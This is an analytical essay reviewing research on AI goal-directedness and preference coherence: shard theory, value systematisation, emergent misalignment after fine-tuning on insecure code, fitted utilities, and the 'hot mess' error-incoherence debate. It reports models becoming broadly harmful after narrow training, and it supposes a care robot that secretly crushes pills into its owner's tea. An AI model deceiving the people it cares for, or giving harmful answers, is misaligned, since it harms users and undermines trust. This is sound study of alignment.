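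These arguments are weaker than they look. Networks are biased towards simple *functions*, meaning simple overall behaviour, which need not involve a goal. Always moving right is an example. Pursuing a goal requires planning, which takes computation at every step, whereas a stored rule gives an immediate answer. The argument from storage is good evidence that capable networks will share machinery between tasks, but that machinery could serve many goals just as well as a few. And if a network stores trillions of bits, cutting its goals from 10,000 bits to 100 frees a negligible fraction of its storage.

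### The case for messy ones

Turner and Quintin Pope have developed an alternative called *shard theory*, which Pope discussed on the podcast AXRP (2023). It draws on how people acquire values during their lives. According to the theory, training builds many separate dispositions, or "shards", and each becomes active in situations like those where reward strengthened it.

Suppose a care robot living with an elderly woman called Ruth was rewarded in training for keeping the kitchen tidy, cheering people up and making sure they took their medicine. Ruth wants to bake with her grandson. When the boy laughs, the robot fetches more flour, and when it sees flour on the floor, it starts to put the bowls away. Its behaviour doesn't fit a fixed trade-off between tidiness and cheerfulness, because the weight it gives each depends on what is in front of it. But it is still good at getting results in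 most situations, and someone who knows its three concerns can predict a good deal of what it does.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, calls this "messy" goal-directedness in a 2023 report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. A "clean" system has a distinct representation of its goal and general machinery for pursuing it, so in principle someone could replace the goal, as a driver changes the destination in a navigation system. In a messy system, goals and skills are tangled together. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* uses two animals to illustrate the difference between united and divided behaviour. Treating a laboratory rat as directed towards food helps us predict what it does during an experiment. Some of an infected ant's behaviour helps it survive and reproduce, and some harms its chances, so treating it as pursuing one goal over a whole day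 makes it harder to understand.

The CoinRun agent, whose actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, is a small piece of evidence that training produces messy goals. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) provide a larger one in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They gave 20 language models choices between two tasks and made each model start on the one it picked. One experiment included questions designed to elicit the kind of text that models write when they can write anything, and nearly every model preferred these to all the other types of question. Across models, real estate tasks ranked last among nine sectors of work.

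Wang and colleagues argue that the training objectives don't easily explain such preferences, since developers have no obvious reason to discourage work on real estate. A model might favour the first kind of question merely because it already tends to produce such text, which would be a habit rather than a goal. Either way, training produced dispositions that nobody had asked for. Heylighen expects something similar on a larger scale, because language models absorb the many context-dependent values implicit in human writing.

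Neither messiness nor complexity makes a system safe. Ruth's robot could crush her pills into her tea without telling her, because it is strongly disposed to get people to take their medicine and its training never included a case where doing so conflicted with honesty.

### Would reflection tidy them up?

A system with messy goals might develop simpler ones. In 2023 Ngo proposed that a capable agent may go through *value systematisation*, coming to treat its earlier values as special cases of fewer, simpler and broader ones. He compared this to science, where a general theory replaces many separate rules. Ruth's robot might conclude that tidiness, good cheer and medicine all matter because they keep her well. It might then ask why only Ruth's well-being should count, and end up trying to maximise the health of everyone in the town.

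This would connect intelligence to simple goals more directly than the coherence arguments do. A coherent robot could keep all three of its concerns, but systematisation reduces their number, and a robot that is better at finding general patterns could reduce them further. The resulting goal might also conflict with the robot's original values. A robot that maximises the town's health might leave Ruth alone all day because other people need it more.

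One practical reason to systematise values is that old ones often fail to cover new situations, and the concepts behind them can break down. Stuart Armstrong calls this "model splintering" in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), and gives the example of physicists who found that the ether did not exist. If Ruth moves to a home with a shared kitchen that the staff clean, the robot can no longer work out what to do from "keep the kitchen tidy", but it still can from "keep Ruth well".

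However, the comparison with science is imperfect. Physicists give up a theory when it makes false predictions, but the robot gets no comparable evidence that it was a mistake to care about Ruth in particular. A version of itself that left her alone all day would be worse by its present values. Bales's planning system had the same reason not to give its successor different preferences. To simplify its values, the robot would already have to care about simplicity more than about what it would lose.

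The evidence from people is mixed. Some who reflect on ethics adopt a single principle, such as maximising happiness, and accept its strange consequences. Many others treat a strange consequence as a reason to reject the principle, and keep several values that they can't reduce to one. Even if a machine did systematise, we might not be able to predict which principle it would adopt. The robot's three concerns are special cases both of keeping Ruth well and of doing what her family would approve of. These two principles recommend different things if her family wants her to sell her house.

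### What narrow training teaches

Researchers can't yet watch a machine systematise its values, but they can train a language model on one narrow behaviour and see what else changes. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models, training them further on a small, specialised set of examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then also gave toxic and harmful responses to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. On a selected set of questions, GPT-4o gave harmful answers about 20% of the time.

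Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the flawed code as educational. So learning to write flawed code was not enough to cause it, and what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions apparently mattered.

One explanation is that models tend to learn the simpler rule. "Give harmful answers" fits the training examples as well as "give harmful answers when someone asks for code", and it is shorter. Some researchers describe the result as the model taking on an evil persona. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the idea that the broad solution is easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues varied the course of training, looking for a model that fitted the narrow examples equally well but did less harm elsewhere, and found no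 strong cases. They also found that the harm varied across questions, which a general rule to give harmful answers would not explain by itself.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, explain the unevenness by how similar a prompt is to the training data. They measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the average training example in the original model's internal activity. They then fine-tuned models on flawed code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and had GPT-5.4 rate how harmful the models' answers were. Answers tended to be less harmful the further the prompt was from the training data. The average rank correlation over 12 combinations of model and data was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship. Models that were merely instructed to act evil did not show this pattern consistently.

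The form of the examples mattered as well as their content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or flawed code as advice, the rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 52.5%. They also took a model trained on bad medical advice and removed the pattern of activity associated with its misalignment, which reduced its rate of harmful answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. When they instead removed the pattern found in a model trained on flawed code, the rate rose to 15.28%. If both models had acquired the same evil persona, removing either pattern should have reduced harmful answers.

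The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues first averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20. GPT-5.4's ratings also agreed only moderately with human readers' ratings. The phenomenon itself is sensitive to details of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With the lengths equalised, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that misalignment from narrow training appears across model families and sizes, but that researchers still disagree about why it spreads so far.

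Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples affects its answers on many subjects, but the effect weakens as the subjects become less similar to the examples, by the model's own measure of similarity. The results so far therefore look more like the greenhouse's weighted average than its straight line. If the model had learned the short rule "give harmful answers", it would give them on every subject, and if it had learned a list of separate rules, it would give none outside the training subject. But these experiments measure answers to single questions, and the same model often answers a question harmfully on one attempt and harmlessly on the next. We can therefore learn from them how dispositions spread from narrow training, but much less about whether a model would pursue a harmful result through a long task despite obstacles.

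## Do language models' preferences become more coherent as the models improve?

Answers to single questions can still show whether a model's preferences fit together. A researcher can ask a language model to compare many pairs of outcomes, check its answers for cycles, and look for a utility function that reproduces those answers. The first large study of this kind found that bigger models were more coherent. Later studies used harder tests and had mixed results.

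### Fitting utilities to answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They tested 23 language models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary. Each question described two outcomes, labelled A and B, and the model had to choose one by replying with its letter. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the outcomes in case a model favoured one position. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to select mainly pairs whose order was still uncertain.

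To turn the answers into utilities, they used a method that the psychologist Louis Thurstone devised in the 1920s. An outcome's utility is not a fixed number but varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose a kayak, a parrot and a horse have mean utilities of 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2, each with a variance of 0.5. Then the model should choose the kayak over the parrot 73% of the time, the parrot over the horse 73% of the time, and the kayak over the horse 88% of the time. If it chose the kayak over the horse only half the time, no means and variances would fit all three results.

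Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models' preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. A model that answered at random would form one a quarter of the time, because two of the eight ways to answer the three pairwise comparisons are cycles. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices also predicted its other choices more accurately in larger models.

The scale of these utilities comes from how much a model's answers vary, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's comes from the risks an agent will accept. The two scales can differ, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If $100 has a fitted utility of 1 and nothing has −1, the lottery's fitted utility should be 0. The average gap between a lottery's fitted utility and its expected utility shrank as models became more capable. The same happened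 when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. The largest models therefore come closer to maximising expected utility, but they still don't do it exactly.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested 20 other scenarios in which one state could lead to another, as hard work can lead to a promotion. Larger models' utilities for the earlier states depended more closely on what those states were likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers changed the probabilities so that, for instance, hard work made promotion less likely.

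They also asked models to answer questions in their own words, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, did so 36.6% of the time, and 30.0% after Mazeika and colleagues trained it to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This is some evidence that fitted utilities predict answers in a model's own words as well as one-letter answers, though the link was weak in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the choices were hypothetical.

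### What a good fit shows

A good fit shows that a model's answers to many separate questions come close to a single ranking, which also predicts its answers to further questions. This is much more informative than a proof that some utility function exists. The ranking is also fairly stable. GPT-4o had similar utilities when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, relabelled the options or put long stretches of programming text before the questions.

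However, the trend with size may have little to do with values. The smallest model Mazeika and colleagues list has only half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and models that small may often fail to follow the question. If a model answers "A" whatever the outcomes are, its answers don't rank the outcomes. As models get better at following questions, their answers depend more on the outcomes, and cycles become rarer.

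More capable models also predict people's preferences more accurately. Nearly everyone would rather see poverty fall than get a kayak, and would rather get a kayak than see an asteroid devastate the Earth. A model that merely reproduced common opinion would rank these three outcomes without a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, and they suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text.

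They also found that larger models choose more decisively, which they interpret as growing completeness. But completeness doesn't require decisiveness, because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences. A forced choice can also hide a preferential gap, like the one between the egg and the album.

One of the study's results suggests a kind of incoherence. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another sum up to 60 months later. The larger the model, the closer its answers came to *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a payment falls quickly over the first months of waiting and more slowly after that. Many people discount the future this way, and it can make them change their minds as the payments get closer.

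Suppose an agent values a payment *t* months away at its amount divided by 1 + 0.25*t*. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in a month, which is worth only $960 to it. But it prefers $1,200 in 13 months, worth $282, to $1,000 in 12 months, worth $250. A year later, it will want to switch to the $1,000, and may pay to do so. An agent that discounts every month at the same rate never reverses its choice. Mazeika and colleagues asked only about delays that start now, so we don't know whether the models would reverse their choices.

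### What if the model need not choose?

When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns these answers into an even split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. They support this by showing that utilities fitted to the averaged answers predict other choices much better. That is a good reason to average, but a model might also give the same letter in both orders because it has a preferential gap, or because it hasn't understood the question.

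How we interpret close choices affects the study's most striking result. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve of the form

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

for each country, where *N* is the number of lives. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were equal to one Japanese life.

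Because logarithms grow slowly, a modest preference can produce a large ratio. Suppose *a* is 0.2 for both countries, *b* is 0.46 higher for Japan, and every variance is 0.5. Then one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives, but by Thurstone's formula the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 68% of the time.

In 2025, Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a neutral option, and the model always chose it. The model may still have preferences, because developers train models not to take sides on sensitive subjects, and a model trained this way could still favour one side whenever it has to choose. But a ranking that appears only when a model can't decline to answer is weak evidence of what the model would do when it can decline.

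### Does a preference survive an improvement?

If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome, making a seven-rung ladder. For example, a ladder about an illness might run from a patient who survives in constant pain to one who recovers completely. Human reviewers flagged 35 ladders for revision, GPT-5.5 then checked all 146, and 100 passed.

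Ajayi and colleagues compared every rung with 30 fixed statements on other subjects, 20 times each, half in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives seven win rates, one per rung. A model passes if the win rate never falls from one rung to the next.

Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%, and none exceeded 80.1%. Yet when the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they preferred the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. So a model's preferences might form a cycle, in which it prefers a complete recovery to a partial one, the partial recovery to some statement, and that statement to the complete recovery.

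Six models took the test both with and without *reasoning* (writing out intermediate steps before answering). The table shows the percentage of ladder–statement pairings that each model passed.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
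| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Coherence did not rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the much older and smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed 60.0% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones might make the small ones more coherent. Reasoning helped five of the six models, especially the three GPT-5.4 models, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

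Ajayi and colleagues intended the test to be strict. A model with an 8% chance of going wrong at each of the six steps between rungs would pass only about 61% of the time (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61). The models clearly responded to the rungs, since a curve that never falls accounted, on average, for 93% of the variation in a model's win rates. The lowest score, 10.1%, came from a version of GLM-4.5 before any training as an assistant. Ajayi and colleagues calculated its win rates from the probabilities it gave to each answer. These are almost never exactly equal, so even a tiny drop probably counted as a failure.

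A model can also pass without responding to the rungs at all. One that always answered "A" would have a win rate of 50% on every rung and pass every time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average win rate also varied notably little from rung to rung. That is coherent if its preferences depend far more on the subject than on the rung, but it makes the test easier to pass.

Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures reflect real incoherence, because win rates were usually close to 0 or 1 rather than one half. However, they ran the models at temperature 0, a setting at which a model nearly always gives its most probable answer. A model that only slightly favours an option will then choose it almost every time, so a win rate near 0 or 1 doesn't show that the preference is strong.

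The failures could also come from preferential gaps, which no utility function fits but which needn't cost a model anything.

Pass rates also varied by subject. With reasoning, they averaged 89% for life and species, but 39% for personal freedom and 43% for religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest this is because models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but the study had only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

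### Do the amounts agree?

Someone can rank options consistently and still give inconsistent answers about how much better one is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In some questions, they asked for the highest price the person would pay for one item. In others, they showed two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to find the offers equally attractive.

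Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $300 for a plain hotel room and up to $380 for one with a view. The plain room costs $250 and the one with a view costs $300, so she would gain $50 from the first and $80 from the second. The price of the room with a view could therefore rise by $30 before she stopped preferring it. If the model also estimates that this price would have to fall by $20 before she preferred that room, its estimates imply different choices.

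Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions 15 times each and averaged the answers, so that variation between attempts would largely cancel out. They divided the questions into nine sets and tested whether a single dollar value for each item could explain all the answers in a set. The test rejected this explanation in every set for five of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and in four sets for Qwen 3.6 27B.

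With the best possible values, the typical error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers. Qwen passed the most tests but had the largest error on hotels. It may have passed more tests because its answers varied more, which makes inconsistencies harder to detect.

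These results concern a model's estimates of someone else's preferences, and those estimates might be inconsistent even if the model's own preferences were not. The test also assumes that an extra dollar matters equally to that person however much she has already spent. Ford and colleagues did not test people, whose answers about prices are known to depend on the wording of the question. Still, the results show that a developer can't assume a model's numerical answers come from one utility function, even when its choices between options look orderly.

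### Choices that have consequences

Mazeika and colleagues measured *stated preferences*, which are what someone claims to prefer when nothing depends on the answer. *Revealed preferences* are the ones someone shows by making choices that have consequences. The two often differ in people and may differ in language models too. Wang and colleagues measured revealed preferences by requiring each model to begin the task it chose.

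The more capable models were more coherent. Across the 20 models, the correlation between a general measure of capability and the frequency of cycles (on a logarithmic scale) was −0.67 for choices between questions to answer. Capability also correlated with the strength of the models' preferences, at 0.51.

But many models strongly favoured options in one position. On tasks taken from real occupations, Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first of two equally attractive tasks by odds of 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues put the options in random order and counted cycles in the models' actual choices, so a model that always chose the first option would produce cycles as often as one that chose at random. When they excluded the models with strong position biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions and to −0.25 for occupational tasks. The second correlation is not statistically significant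 with only 13 models.

Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, because a cyclic preference is incoherent whatever causes it. I think they are right if the question is whether someone could exploit a model. But a model that improves only by becoming less sensitive to the order of the options hasn't acquired more coherent values, so the other figures are a better guide to whether values become more coherent.

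Models that reasoned before answering had much smaller position biases on average. Ajayi and colleagues also found that reasoning usually helps. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model consider both options more fully.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

If a model's ranking of outcomes is a set of goals, the model should try harder when a preferred outcome depends on its effort. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first used Thurstone's method to fit utilities in four areas: saving the lives of people of different religions, saving the lives of people of different nationalities, saving the lives of animals of different species, and political policies. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

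They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that the task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did each task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not told what the sponsor had promised, judged which piece was better.

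Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of non-tied comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome. Work done for preferred outcomes also did no better than work done for no outcome at all.

The models could do better work, since adding a plea for effort while keeping the promised outcome the same gave Zhou and Ackerman work that won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. Telling a model that it was "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse than promising nothing, with a win rate of 40.5%. A promised consequence can therefore affect the quality of a model's work, but a model's own ranking didn't predict the effect.

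A model might care about the outcomes and still write equally well for both. It may not believe in the sponsor, or its training may have taught it to do every task properly whatever the reward, so that only an instruction about effort changes how hard it tries. It may also have had reason to try hard for both outcomes, since in three of the four areas even the less preferred one saved lives. But even if one of these explanations is right, the ranking doesn't predict how hard the model works. In earlier experiments by Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman mention, models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on their performance.

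### How can all these results be true?

A single model could produce all of these results if it had learned a rough ranking of outcomes from human writing. The ranking might place a fall in poverty far above a kayak, but be vague about whether a partial recovery from an illness is better than a modest tax cut. Most triples drawn at random from 500 varied outcomes contain large differences, so the model's answers would rarely form cycles. Ajayi and colleagues' ladders repeatedly compare two nearly identical outcomes with the same statement. When the statement is about as good as the rungs, small changes of wording could change the answer, and the model fails if it gets one step wrong.

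A model might answer a question about prices by recalling typical prices, and a question about two offers by comparing their features. Its training need not have made these two calculations agree. The model could also write an essay using what it has learned about good essays, without drawing on its ranking of outcomes. Similarly, a court interpreter may have firm and consistent views about charities, yet translate no better when her fee goes to her favourite one.

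The evidence that coherence increases with capability is fairly good for forced choices between very different outcomes, and weaker for harder tests. We can infer little from it about whether more capable models are more goal-directed. A goal has to help predict how a system acts in many circumstances, and Zhou and Ackerman found that a ranking that predicted nearly all of a model's stated choices did not help predict the quality of its work.

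### Are the fitted utilities simple?

Thurstone's method gives every outcome its own mean and variance, so it uses 1,000 numbers to describe 500 outcomes. These numbers don't have to follow any simple rule, so a good fit is no evidence that the model's goal is simple.

We could test for simplicity by counting bits, as with the warehouse robot. Writing out a ranking of 500 outcomes takes about 3,800 bits. If a model cared only about gaining power, a short rule and a few corrections would reproduce its ranking in far fewer bits.

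Mazeika and colleagues similarly scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI. For power gained without coercion, the models' utilities were moderately correlated with the scores, and the correlation didn't change with model size. For coercive power, the correlation became strongly negative in most of the larger models. This is evidence against a simple desire for power, at least in the models' stated preferences.

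Some parts of the rankings do have short descriptions. Mazeika and colleagues used a logarithmic curve with only two parameters to describe a model's utilities for any number of lives in a given country, although they discarded the cases where the curve fitted badly. Wang and colleagues found that models were more likely to choose the shorter of two tasks when the work was tedious, like sorting words, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. But each pattern covers a single kind of choice, and the curve needs different parameters for every country. Zhou and Ackerman's figure of 94.4% likewise comes from 28 separate rankings, one for each model in each area.

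A model's utilities might be simpler when expressed in terms of the network's internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues tried to predict each outcome's utility from a weighted sum of that activity. In larger models, these predictions matched the model's choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. So a large model's internal activity contains something close to a score for how good an outcome is. The sum that extracts this score is simple, but it relies on the rest of the network to compute whatever makes a fall in poverty score higher than a kayak. A model that had only learned how people rate outcomes could contain the same score, and nobody has found a short rule for those ratings.

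## Do more capable models fail by pursuing a wrong goal or by being inconsistent?

A model that ranks outcomes consistently can still fail in two ways at the tasks people give it. A bookkeeping program that always pays invoices into the same wrong account behaves as if it had a wrong goal, while one that picks a different wrong account each time behaves as if it had no goal. Most warnings about powerful AI concern the first kind of failure. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that systems tend towards the second kind as they become more intelligent. His "hot mess theory of intelligence" is nearly the opposite of what Omohundro predicted.

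### A survey of sixty entities

Sohl-Dickstein tested his idea on 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, without telling them his hypothesis. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He asked the six to judge coherence by how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function, how well it fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself.

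Sohl-Dickstein asked one group of people to rank living creatures, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and a second group to rank them by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called his results suggestive rather than definitive. He also suggested that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones and only seem less so because people understand fewer of their reasons for acting, which would undermine his results.

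Readers discussing the post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* on the forum LessWrong also objected that people call a thing coherent when a simple description fits it. An oak tree seems more coherent than a rat, but an oak that needs water will never pull a lever that dispenses it.

Another objection was that the list included only well-known organisations. Suppose organisations score from 1 to 10 for intelligence and for coherence, the two scores are unrelated across all organisations, and only those with a total of at least 12 become well known. A well-known organisation with a 3 for coherence must then have at least a 9 for intelligence, so the two scores will be negatively related among well-known organisations.

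The harshest critic wrote a parody in which amoebas reassure themselves that humans are too incoherent to be dangerous, although people kill amoebas every time they pour bleach down a drain. The raters placed the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, yet its laws bind everyone in the country. Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this objection, suggesting that effectiveness is roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction applied coherently. An agent that coherently applies 60% of its 100 units of capability would then have an effectiveness of 60, while one that applies 20% of 1,000 units would have 200. More intelligent systems could therefore get more done even if the survey is right that they are less coherent.

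### Dividing errors into two parts

Sohl-Dickstein later joined a team that replaced these opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same tasks at least 30 times each and divided their errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average behaviour and the right behaviour. Variance measures how widely the model's attempts at the same question scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when none of its error is consistent across attempts.

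In the coding tasks, a program scores 1 for each test it passes and 0 for each it fails. Suppose a model writes the program many times, and 80% of its attempts pass a particular test. Its average score on that test is 0.8, so the squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. These add up to 0.2, the failure rate, and the error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8.

For a single test with any pass rate *p* below 1, the measure equals the pass rate, because the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and the error is 1 − *p*, so their ratio is *p*. Over many tests, the measure is the chance that a new attempt at the same test would succeed after a randomly chosen failure. A high value means that trying again would fix most failures.

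In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. Even the best of these are well behind the models of late 2026. The tasks included the software problems in SWE-bench, multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and questions about AI safety. On a question about being disconnected, one of the most variable cases, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt.

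### Longer reasoning and larger models

On all these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Much of this could be due to difficulty, since models reason longer about harder questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent.

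This comparison accounts for question difficulty but doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can support any of them. Long attempts would then reach a wider range of answers, whichever model wrote them. When Hägele and colleagues let the models reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

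Averaging several attempts helped more. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. But an agent can't rely on averaging when a single attempt can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a customer's files.

The results for model size were mixed. On the easiest general knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently. On the hardest, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but error-incoherence did not rise with size for Meta's Llama 3 models on the hardest questions.

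Hägele and colleagues also built an artificial case in which the goal was completely clear. A simple program walks downhill to the lowest point of the function

*f*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*),

where *x* is a position in four dimensions, *b* is the lowest point, and the matrix *A* makes the valley 50 times as sharply curved in one direction as in another. They trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to copy the program's steps. Each network then had to find its own way down from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps each time. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom. But the average finishing point approached the bottom faster than the scatter around it shrank, so error-incoherence rose with size.

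Hägele and colleagues conclude that larger networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. Unlike in the other experiments, the networks always took the step to which they assigned the highest probability, so the variation came from the different starting points rather than from random choices of step.

### What does error-incoherence count?

RobertM soon criticised the paper in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objecting that error-incoherence has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 scores almost 1, although it hardly ever makes a mistake, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores 0. RobertM also objected to treating bias in the valley experiment as a sign of a wrong goal, because a small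 network that never reaches the bottom fails from a lack of ability rather than a different goal.

The problem is worse for multiple-choice questions, because Hägele and colleagues mainly used a different kind of average for them, the geometric mean. When a model answers with a single letter, they assign a probability of nearly 1 to that letter and 10⁻¹² to each of the others. Suppose a question has two options and a model gets it right 60% of the time. The geometric mean is about 10⁻⁴·⁸ for the right option and 10⁻⁷·² for the wrong one. The first is about 250 times the second, so after rescaling them to add up to 1, the "average" answer gives the right option a probability of 99.6%. By this measure the model has almost no bias, and nearly all its error counts as variance.

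| Right answers out of 100 | Wrong answers out of 100 | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.11 |

A model that is right 90% of the time gets almost the same coherence score as one that is right 60% of the time, although the second is wrong four times as often. A model that is usually wrong looks much more coherent than either.

One of the paper's authors replied to RobertM that "coherence" had been a confusing word, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" was a more precise name for what they had measured, which was whether a model makes the same error each time it attempts a task. The author said they had not studied how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt point in the same direction. The author also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The revised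 version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier abstract used "incoherence". In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) then showed in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* how error-incoherence can rise with model size even when models become more consistent. They calculate that error-incoherence over a set of questions is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers.

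Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 50 of 100 questions, and is right 80% of the time on the other 50. For every 100 answers, about 60 are wrong and 10 differ from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is 10/60, or 0.17. A large model always gives the same wrong answer to only 10 questions, and is right 90% of the time on the other 90. For every 100 answers, about 19 are wrong and 9 differ from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is 9/19, or 0.47. The large model changes its answer less often and makes about a third as many errors, yet its error-incoherence is almost three times as high.

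Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families:

- how widely a model's answers to a question are spread (their entropy);
- how often two attempts at the same question disagree;
- how often an attempt differs from the model's most common answer;
- how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right.

On the hardest fifth of the general knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. The same was true of the science questions. Larger models were therefore more consistent in the everyday sense, even where their error-incoherence was higher.

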